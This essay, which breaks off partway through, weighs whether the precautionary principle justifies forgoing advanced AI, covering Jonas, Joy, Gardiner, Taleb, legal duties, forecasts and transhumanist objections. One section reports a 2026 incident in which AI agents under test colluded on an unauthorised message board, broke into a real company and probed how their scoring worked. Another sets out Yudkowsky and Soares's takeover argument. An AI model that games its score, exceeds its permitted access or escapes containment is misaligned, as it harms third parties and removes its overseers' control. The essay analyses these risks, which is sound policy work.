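# The precautionary principle and the decision to build advanced AI, and whether a ban would only leave that decision to a few actors

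## What the precautionary principle says and what forgoing advanced AI would mean

The precautionary principle is a rule for decisions that people must make before scientists can predict the outcome. Under this rule, when an activity threatens serious harm, uncertainty about the threat does not excuse failing to act against it. Governments first applied the principle to air and sea pollution, and later to food, public health and genetically modified organisms.

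Some writers on AI now ask whether the same rule gives humanity a reason not to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, is the upper end of that range. The harm they fear is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the principle already obliges states to regulate AI because of this risk. Not building advanced AI at all is a much bigger step than regulating it, and whether the principle supports that step depends a good deal on which version is used.

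The question is practical because, as of October 2026, the leading AI systems write working software, solve research-level problems in mathematics and complete computer tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. They still make mistakes and work largely under human direction, and specialists disagree about how far they are from advanced AI.

### From German air-pollution law to the European Commission

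The principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle". According to *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, German lawmakers developed it in the 1970s while preparing legislation on air pollution. The federal government took it up in a 1976 environmental report and again in 1986 guidelines.

Under the older legal rule of danger prevention, the state had to stop environmental damage that it could foresee with reasonable probability. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021) by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, the precautionary principle added to this rule by letting the state act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk. Whoever causes the risk must then refute those indications. The agency leaves the choice of response to legislators, whose options range from gathering information to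 an outright prohibition.

Some bad experiences with waiting for proof lay behind the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Bourguignon adds leaded petrol, which was used from the 1920s to the 1990s. Researchers have since associated it with brain damage in children.

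International agreements adopted the idea in the 1980s, and the amount of evidence they required soon fell. In 1987 ministers from the North Sea countries accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was clear proof that they did damage. In 1990 they promised to act on persistent, toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The ministers knew that these substances were toxic and built up in living things, but were prepared to act without proof that the emissions had caused damage.

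The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, states agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The Maastricht Treaty of the same year made the principle part of European law without defining it.

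In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators produced a more demanding wording at Wingspread, in a private meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). The text appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants judged that regulation based on risk assessment had failed to protect health and the environment. They asked corporations and individuals, as well as governments, to take a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". The statement binds nobody because the meeting was private, but philosophers and critics cite it about as often as the Rio Declaration.

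Two years later, the European Commission tried to make the principle practical for officials to apply in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It wanted officials to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure they then took had to be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and open to review as the science improved. The Commission wrote that a total ban may be out of proportion in some cases and the only possible response in others.

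The Commission also called precaution a full-fledged general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues' argument for a legal duty depends on precaution having this status, but Bourguignon reports that some legal scholars regard it as no more than a non-binding political guideline.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Nearly all these wordings have the same three parts, which the philosopher of science Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes as a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Together they form a conditional: if an activity could do harm of a certain severity, and the evidence for this meets a certain standard, then someone must take a certain kind of measure. People who say they accept the precautionary principle may have quite different views of how severe the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what measure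 is required.

The harm condition sets how bad the possible outcome must be. For AI, this is the easy condition to meet, because an existential catastrophe would be both serious and irreversible, and the Rio Declaration requires only one of the two.

The knowledge condition sets how well supported the threat must be. The Rio wording rules out demanding full certainty but does not set a minimum level of evidence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, or none at all. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Decisions about advanced AI are made under uncertainty or ignorance.

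Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that most experts who warn of one do not claim the probability is high. They cite a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which over a third of respondents thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A poll of specialists is some evidence that a threat is plausible, but anyone who wants the kind of evidence a toxicology study provides will say that the knowledge condition remains unmet. A writer at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site for teaching ethics, takes roughly this position, accepting that AI meets the harm condition but doubting that it meets the knowledge condition.

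Then there is the remedy, and this is where the wordings differ most.

| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Serious or irreversible" environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Dangerous effects at odds with the level of protection the Community has chosen |
| Knowledge | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links may remain unproven | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
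| Remedy | No delay on grounds of uncertainty | Take precautionary measures | Proportionate measures, open to review |
| Cost | Only cost-effective measures | No cost clause, but a duty to examine all alternatives, including no action | Weigh costs and benefits, including non-economic ones |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent of the activity | Case by case |

### Weak and strong versions

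Weak versions of the principle permit precaution under uncertainty but seldom require it, and Rio is the standard example. It rules out uncertainty as a reason for not acting but leaves other reasons available. A government could decline to act because the measure cost too much or because it lacked the means without breaking Principle 15, since states undertook to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities" and only through cost-effective measures.

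Strong versions of the principle require precaution. The Wingspread participants wrote that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, without requiring that the harm be serious or the measures cost-effective. Steel describes strong versions a little more narrowly, as requiring precaution against any serious and scientifically plausible hazard. Critics call the weak version trivial, and they call the strong one incoherent because precautions carry risks too. Bourguignon places the versions on a three-step scale. The minimal reading is that uncertainty does not justify inaction, the median is that it justifies action, and the maximal is that it requires legislation until someone has proved that there is no hazard.

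The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose ten years of research neither confirm nor refute that an activity is dangerous. The activity goes ahead if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but waits if the proponent has to prove it safe. For a technology whose dangers may become apparent only once it exists, who bears the burden could decide whether it is built.

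European authorities already reverse the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the European Commission's text. The Commission refused to make this a general rule and warned against confusing precaution with a search for zero risk. A developer could never prove complete harmlessness but might be able to bring the risk below an agreed level. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

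Bourguignon reports that most experts agree the precautionary principle does not call for any specific measure, such as a ban or a reversed burden of proof. Anyone who uses the principle to argue for forgoing advanced AI therefore needs both a strong version of it and a reason to think that no milder measure would be enough.

### What there is to forgo

"Forgoing advanced AI" can mean several things. The proposals differ in what they forbid, in whom they bind and in how long they last.

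The most sweeping way to forgo advanced AI would be to ban research towards it, including experiments, publications and perhaps theoretical work. This would be a form of relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology's development, which the computer scientist Bill Joy called for in 2000. Relinquishment can be broad, covering a whole field, or fine-grained, covering only specific dangerous designs. A research ban tends to be broad whatever its drafters intend, because much of the work that might lead to advanced AI also improves translation software or medical imaging.

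A narrower ban would allow research but forbid training above a set amount of compute. Developers train a system by running large amounts of data through it to give it its abilities. This takes a great deal of compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold gives inspectors a number to check and keeps smaller systems legal. However, it is an imperfect proxy for the capabilities that concern lawmakers, because better methods can produce a more capable system with the same compute.

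A ban has no end date, whereas a moratorium forbids development until a set date or until developers or regulators have met stated conditions. In an open letter of March 2023, industry leaders asked for a moratorium of six months, but Druzin and colleagues note that no pause took place. A conditional moratorium is closer to the approach of the European Commission, which wanted precautionary measures to last as long as the science remained inconclusive and the risk too high. If nobody could ever meet the conditions, the moratorium would in effect be a ban.

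Lastly, a single company or state can decline to build advanced AI whatever the others do. This requires no treaty or inspectors, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building it. The Rio Declaration places the duty of precaution on states, so a company acting alone would have to look to something like the Wingspread statement for a principle that applies to it directly.

All four differ from regulating how people use existing AI, which is most of what current law does. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for providers according to the level of risk and bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people. Those bans cover particular practices and don't limit how capable a system may become. Druzin and colleagues criticize the Act for not directly addressing the risk of human extinction. The closest thing to an exception in their survey of the law is a Californian bill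 on the safe development of the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have regulated the development of such models without banning it.

### Two arguments

The precautionary case for abstaining can take this form. It relies on a strong version of the principle, introduced in the third premise.

1. Advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe, which would be irreversible.
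2. This threat is plausible on present evidence, although nobody can give it a reliable probability.
3. When an activity poses a plausible threat of irreversible catastrophe, its proponents must show that it is acceptably safe before they go ahead.
4. Nobody has shown this for advanced AI, and no measure short of abstaining would reduce the threat enough.

Therefore humanity should forgo advanced AI, at least until someone has shown that building it is acceptably safe.

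Its main rival here, the deferral argument, can grant that advanced AI is dangerous. Its target is the remedy.

1. A ban would leave in place the motives for building advanced AI and much of the knowledge that the work requires.
2. Some actors would therefore carry on, either in secret or under an exemption, and sooner or later one of them would probably succeed.
3. Those actors would be few, and they would answer to fewer people than developers who work in the open.
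4. It is worse for a few unaccountable actors to decide whether and how to build advanced AI than for a wider public to decide it openly.

Therefore a ban would not prevent advanced AI. It would postpone the decision and leave it to the people least fit to take it.

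## The case that precaution requires forgoing advanced AI

The precautionary case for abstaining depends most on its third premise, that whoever wants to build advanced AI must first show that it is acceptably safe. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the European Commission made this a general rule, so its proponents have to argue for it. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made an early argument for it in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

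### Jonas and the bad prognosis

Jonas was writing about technologies whose long-term effects nobody can predict. Experts will produce both hopeful and disastrous forecasts, and a government has to decide which to act on. Jonas's rule was to give the bad prognosis priority over the good. He called this a "heuristic of fear", because people often notice what they value only when they imagine losing it. He intended the rule for choices that put at risk the survival of humanity or of a recognizably human life, not for everyday choices, where people can recover from their mistakes.

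Jonas gave several reasons for such a lopsided rule. Evolution works in small steps and can absorb its errors, while modern technology moves in large steps that leave little time to correct them. Once a technology gathers momentum, people are also much less free to stop it than they were to start it. His main reason was moral. He thought that a person may gamble his own fortune, and perhaps his life, but that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, because humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing. He made an exception for a leader who risks everything to avert a supreme evil, but not for one who does so to win a supreme good.

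For Jonas, even a supreme good, such as the abundance or the end of disease that developers promise, would not be enough to justify building advanced AI. Developers who say that humanity will probably perish without it are appealing to his exception, and would have to show that the danger is real.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Holm objected in 2002 that anyone who systematically discounts evidence in one direction will end up with distorted beliefs, and may do more harm than good in the long run. Other philosophers answer that a scientist is looking for the truth and should treat good and bad news alike, while a regulator is trying to avoid harm and can reasonably act on a threat that the scientist considers unproven. This seems right, but it makes Jonas's rule about how to act rather than what to believe. The rule also needs a test of which forecasts to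 take seriously, because someone can produce a disastrous forecast for almost any invention.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) applies Jonas to AI. Klotz bases the bad prognosis on general intelligence itself, whereas most writers trace the danger to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species using it. He thinks even a well-aligned system would inherit this liability. The comparison is weak evidence, because there is only one generally intelligent species to judge by and most species without general intelligence have died out. Klotz concludes only that the burden of proof shifts to the builders, and says he is not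 arguing for an end to AI research.

### What Joy wanted to give up

Jonas gave a rule but did not list technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) singled out three. They were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems.

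Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies could replicate themselves. An engineered virus, a molecular machine or a robot that can copy itself may go on multiplying after its makers have lost control, so a single laboratory accident could cause a catastrophe. Joy added that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge, which individuals and small groups can acquire. Companies were also doing most of the work, and he saw no profit for anyone in publicizing the dangers.

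Joy considered two other remedies first. One was to colonize space, which would leave most people behind and might take the problem along. The other was to build defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but he thought such a system might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which he proposed to achieve "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This sounds very broad and goes further than most later proposals, but his examples are narrower. In genetic engineering, he feared an artificial plague, but thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care. In robotics, he seems to have wanted to avoid an intelligent machine that can make evolved copies of itself, which he thought might be possible by 2030.

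Joy's concern about self-replication applies even more to today's AI than to the robots he imagined. A trained system is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it without a factory. But running the copies takes specialized computers, and training a leading system takes enormous data centres. Joy was wrong, at least so far, to say that the dangerous technologies would not require large facilities. The lone inventor he described is unlikely to be the first to build advanced AI, and this also affects whether inspectors could enforce a ban.

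In 2008 Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, replied that the part of Joy's case about robots fails. Joy had found some merit in a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, in which people leave so many decisions to machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Bringsjord considered Kaczynski's argument fallacious. He also objected to Joy's assumption that a person is ultimately software that could run in different bodies, because nobody had come close to explaining consciousness in terms of machinery. He saw no sign of intelligent robots either, since after more than fifty years of research no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler. He concluded that the danger to fear was what some people might do with robots.

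The toddler comparison is less convincing now than when it was made. The point about consciousness counts against one of Joy's worries, that people who moved their minds into machines would no longer be human, because it gives a reason to doubt that anyone could move a mind into a machine. It does not reduce the danger of self-replication, since a virus multiplies without being conscious. Bringsjord concluded that nobody can know from Joy's reasoning that the future is dark. A defender of precaution can accept this, because the principle requires only that a threat be plausible.

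Bringsjord's own research is a more useful challenge, because it bears on the fourth premise, that no milder measure would be enough. He and a colleague were working on robots whose conduct would be governed by a formal logic of obligation and permission. If developers could build advanced AI this way, they might be able to show that it is safe. However, today's leading systems learn their behaviour in training, and no one has found a way to give them comparable guarantees.

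### When the worst outcome should decide

Jonas and Joy both base the decision on the worst outcome. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why nobody should always follow it. One option yields 7 units of value in the favourable scenario and 6 in the unfavourable one, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the favourable scenario is 99% likely.

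In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked when the rule is reasonable all the same. Drawing on John Rawls, he arrived at these conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.
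4. The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. A family that insures its house gives up money it will hardly miss to rule out a loss it could not bear.

Advanced AI easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since hardly anyone would call human extinction acceptable. But the worst outcome of forgoing advanced AI must also be acceptable, which depends on what else threatens humanity. Whether the threat from AI is realistic depends on evidence discussed later.

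The condition about probabilities holds fairly well. Nobody has built advanced AI, so there are no past cases to count. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible case of uncertainty in the decision theorists' sense, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk. Someone could object that experts do give probabilities, and that even rough ones count. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a reply. A person may focus on bad scenarios because they dislike unknown odds, or because worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are precise. The article considers the second reason a better basis for the precautionary principle. On that basis, the case for abstaining could survive even if good estimates became available. But bad outcomes might deserve more attention without deserving all of it, in which case large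 enough gains could outweigh them.

That makes the condition about gains the hardest to meet. The family with the insured house gives up only a small premium, but humanity might be giving up great wealth and cures for most diseases, and someone dying of one of those diseases doesn't care "relatively little" about a cure. Defenders of abstaining can appeal to the economist Jonathan Aldred, who reads the condition as being about outcomes that no gain, however large, could outweigh. Extinction is a good candidate, but on this reading the condition adds little to the one about unacceptable outcomes. A more modest answer is that people who abstain from advanced AI could keep narrower systems, including those that help with medical research, so they would lose only what advanced AI adds.

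They can also point out that a moratorium only postpones the gains. Future generations would still receive them, but people who die in the meantime would not, and harm from delay is the transhumanists' main complaint. The argument doesn't apply to a permanent ban. If the benefits are as large as enthusiasts expect, giving them up for ever might itself be an existential catastrophe, since the definition includes a drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. So Gardiner's conditions could support a moratorium if the gains can wait, but it is hard to see how they could support a permanent ban.

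*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about clear cases of precaution. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that these practices cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger. If that is right, a person could take the threat from AI as seriously as Gardiner would and still respond with several different safeguards, without giving up the technology.

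### Ruin and repeated risks

Gardiner has to argue that the gains matter little. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, try to show that the gains need not be weighed at all. They borrow the idea of ruin from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses all his money can't keep playing to win it back, as he could after losing only part of it, and extinction is the equivalent for a species. They therefore consider the destruction of everything much worse than ten times the destruction of a tenth, because recovery is still possible after a partial loss.

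The danger of ruin grows with repetition. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Taking a 1% risk 100 times leaves a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of survival. A smaller risk only takes longer to have the same effect. At one in ten thousand, which is Taleb and colleagues' own example of a small risk, the chance of survival also falls to 37% after 10,000 exposures. With more exposures, it approaches zero. Each risk may look reasonable on its own, but the same reasoning will justify the next one too. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

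Building advanced AI is, up to a point, a repeated exposure. Several companies are training one system after another, each more capable than the last, and any of these systems could be one its developers cannot control. But the formula assumes that the risks are independent and that *p* stays the same, and neither is likely here. If one system is safe, that is some evidence that the next one, built in a similar way, will be safe too. Developers may also learn from each attempt. If the first attempt carries a 1% risk and the risk halves every time after that, the chance of surviving an endless series of attempts is about 98%. The risk could equally well rise with each attempt because the systems become more powerful, and ruin would then come sooner than the formula predicts.

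The step to superintelligence may be closer to a single exposure. If the first superintelligence destroyed humanity, there would be no second, and if it were safe, it might help prevent dangerous ones. The chance of survival would be 1 − *p*, and the argument would depend on how large *p* is and how bad ruin would be, with repetition adding nothing to it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm that lasts for ever is infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. This argument would rule out almost any new technology, because almost any has some imaginable path to extinction. By the same reasoning, benefits that lasted for ever would be infinite too. Taleb and colleagues recognise that they need a limit, so they reserve the principle for harm that could spread through the whole system and never be undone. They don't apply it to nuclear power in small amounts, because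 its accidents are local and well studied, but they do apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and have no long evolutionary record.

Advanced AI would fall on the same side as the crops, since copies can spread through computer networks and it has no track record. But the comparison is awkward for the argument, because in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from genetically engineered crops were less safe to eat than others. Taleb and colleagues would answer that evidence of ruin always comes too late. They may be right, but regulators could never approve a technology under a test that no amount of good experience can satisfy. The repetition argument is the stronger part of their case, and it supports slowing down the series of ever more capable systems until developers can show that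 *p* is falling.

### A legal duty to protect life

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law obliges governments to act on the risks of advanced AI, because it protects the right to life. This right forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people against threats from other sources. Their argument depends on extending this duty of protection to an uncertain threat from a technology that private companies are developing.

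Existing decisions support much of the extension. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a human being. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant environmental damage to people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered the danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.

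The difficulty is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain. In cases about protecting individuals from crime, the European Court has required "a real and immediate risk", and an AI catastrophe does not meet that standard. The Human Rights Committee endorses precaution by name only when discussing the environment. Druzin and colleagues answer that a duty to act only at the last minute would protect hardly anyone. This is a sensible reading of the purpose of the right to life, but it goes beyond what these bodies have decided.

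Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to regulate AI, not to ban it. Courts let states choose the means, and the decisions that Druzin and colleagues cite call for licensing, supervision and compulsory safety measures. Druzin and colleagues leave open how AI should be regulated. They come closest to a ban in saying that authorities should keep AI products off the market until the possible harms, including existential ones, are fully understood, which would put the burden of proof on developers. They concede that this reading of the principle does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 decision on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. A rule about the market might also apply too late. If developers can lose control of a system while training or testing it, the catastrophe could happen before they have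 anything to sell.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a halt before that stage. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book, argues roughly as follows.

1. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers.
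2. Many different goals would lead to good performance in training, so the system will probably end up with goals that its developers did not intend. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception.
3. A superintelligence could pursue almost any such goal better with more energy and raw materials, including those that humans need to live. It would not have to hate anyone.
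4. Humans would lose the conflict and could not try again. Developers would have tested their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods would have to work the first time on one that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of the conclusion if developers use anything like present methods. Someone who shared their certainty would not need the precautionary principle, a special rule for uncertainty, to refuse near-certain death. The principle matters to readers who find the argument only fairly persuasive. A reader who gave each step a 60% chance, assuming the steps before it, would give the whole argument a probability of about 13%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate enforcing a worldwide halt.

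Critics reject some steps of this argument. Unlike evolution, developers can examine a system, correct it and train it again, and they train it on a vast amount of human writing, which may bring its goals closer to human ones. Capabilities may also grow gradually enough for developers to learn what they need to know from failures in weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a much stronger one built with the same methods will behave. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building the stronger system, which is why advocates of precaution put so much weight on the burden of proof.

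In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to today's systems. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. The proposal is therefore a conditional moratorium, although the text uses the word "prohibition".

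The condition about consensus puts the burden of proof on the builders. It requires less than proof of complete harmlessness, but the statement does not define a consensus or name anyone to judge when scientists have reached one. If a determined minority could always prevent a consensus, the moratorium would never end. The condition about public support has little to do with precaution. It would apply even to a superintelligence that everybody knew to be safe, because it concerns who is entitled to decide whether to build it. People who make the deferral argument share that concern, but they expect a prohibition to leave the decision to a few actors.

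Other proposals are conditional in the same way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt that might last for years, decades or centuries, and that humanity could lift once it had justified confidence that development would not cause a catastrophe. Narrow systems for biology and medicine would remain legal, so the halt would give up fewer benefits, which makes Gardiner's condition about gains a little easier to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments should set conservative limits before the danger is clearer, because developers might otherwise pass a catastrophic threshold without recognizing it.

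### Whether the threat is plausible enough

All these arguments need the threat to be more than imaginable, and the evidence people cite most often for that is expert opinion. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Randomly chosen groups answered differently worded questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for a third, which was specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI. The averages were higher, between 14% and 20%, because some respondents gave very large numbers.

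Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. A change of wording doubled the median, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects. The answers are three years old, which is a long time in this field.

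Skilled forecasters have given much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, although this does not show that they underestimated the danger.

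Such figures are much weaker evidence than toxicology provides, but they may meet the looser knowledge condition in the Rio Declaration, and people take precautions against much smaller risks of much smaller disasters. Even the superforecasters' figure is about one in 260, and an airline whose flights crashed that often would not be allowed to fly. The comparison is limited because crash rates come from counting past crashes, and the forecasters had no past cases to count.

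An incident in July 2026 gave observers some evidence beyond opinion. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

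This is better evidence for the precautionary case than a poll, because part of the mechanism that people had warned about occurred. The agents pursued something connected to their score that their developers did not want, and they crossed a boundary and cooperated to get it. The incident also suggests that a leading developer could not reliably contain the systems it already had, which makes it harder to believe that anyone can now show advanced AI to be acceptably safe.

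But the agents were in a hacking test, and the attack was far from a catastrophe. Investigators could study it afterwards, so humans had not lost control permanently. The incident shows that a temporary loss of control has happened, but a permanent one is still conjecture. It also gives some support to people who favour regulation over a ban, since the failure came early enough for developers to learn from it.

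### Suffering in the systems themselves

A separate precautionary reason not to build some AI systems is that they might suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, calls this the "Avoidance Strategy". Developers would not build any system whose consciousness was in doubt, so nobody would have to find out whether it was conscious. McClelland objects that people also disagree about which systems are in doubt. Some are confident that today's language models are not conscious, but others are less sure. Building such systems with proportionate precautions is no easier, because it requires estimating how likely a system is to be sentient. He proposes asking instead whether a system has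 states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which researchers can investigate without first solving the problem of consciousness. A system without such states could not suffer even if it were conscious. Unlike a moratorium on superintelligence, a moratorium meant to prevent suffering might therefore permit a very capable system that lacks these states and forbid a much weaker one that has them.

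## The transhumanist case that precaution is over-applied

Transhumanists object that Jonas, Joy and others with similar arguments consider the people advanced AI might kill but neglect those it might save. Verdoux's *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009) defines transhumanism as a movement whose members expect technology to transform human bodies and minds, improving existing capacities and adding new ones. Transhumanists also think people ought to develop such technologies quickly.

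### More's reply to Joy

Max More answered Joy in May 2000 in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), from the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization he had helped to found. More thought relinquishment could not work, which is where the deferral argument starts. But he also called it "ethically appalling" and would have opposed it even if it could work.

Max More compared Bill Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that someone with no evidence either way should bet on God's existence, because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an eternity in heaven and avoid one in hell. More conceded that giving up some technologies would be rational and moral if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and required very little sacrifice. He thought Joy reached this conclusion by overrating the chance that relinquishment would work and understating its harm,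 including the illness and death that the technologies could have prevented.

Critics usually bring up Pascal's wager against arguments that depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. This objection doesn't apply to Joy, who thought the danger was large. The weakest part of the precautionary case is Gardiner's condition that people care relatively little about the gains they give up, and More's complaint about lost benefits is about that condition.

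More said that he too worried about human extinction, and that he saw it happening every day, one person at a time, through ageing and death, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He thought people put up with it only because it had always seemed inevitable, and that their descendants would wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demonstrated for research on ageing.

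People who die of old age leave children, institutions and knowledge behind, while an extinction would leave nobody to inherit them. This difference may matter little to the person who dies. But calling deaths from old age "serial extinction" is fair only if the interests of people now alive matter much more than the existence of future people.

More's boldest claim, which borrowed from Nietzsche, was that mere survival is "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice for people who value the search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress, even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. Jonas held the opposite view, that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence for the sake of a supreme good.

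Many people risk their lives for things they value more than safety, but a test pilot, for example, risks mainly her own life. Someone who builds a dangerous AI also risks the lives of people who would rather be safe. Humanity could also wait fifty years and still search for knowledge afterwards, so More's claim works better against a permanent ban than against a moratorium.

He still wanted developers to take care, and in the same essay he asked for more thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligence. He also hoped people would gradually absorb machine intelligence into their own bodies and organizations, so that they never had to face it as a rival.

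### The proactionary principle and More's six charges

A few years later, More turned this reply into a general rule. The first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* came out of the Extropy Institute's 2004 Vital Progress Summit, whose keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. In version 1.2, from July 2005, More argues that because the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", the burden of proof belongs to those who propose restrictions. This inference is rather hasty, since freedom of movement is valuable too, and airlines still have to show that their planes are airworthy.

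More (2006) lists ten component rules, though he mentions nine in his introduction. Several are about procedure. Decision-makers should use explicit, published forecasting methods, choose disinterested experts, listen to everyone affected, consider all reasonable options including doing nothing, and set a date for revisiting the decision. More also recommends assigning someone to prepare the case against any major decision, which he says almost no company or government agency does. Most supporters of precaution could accept all this, and the European Commission had asked for some of the same things in 2000.

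They would find it harder to accept his six charges against the precautionary principle:

1. People who apply the principle assume the worst about a new technology, and assume that refraining from it will have no disastrous consequences.
2. They spend money and attention on hypothetical dangers, leaving less for established ones such as infection and hunger.
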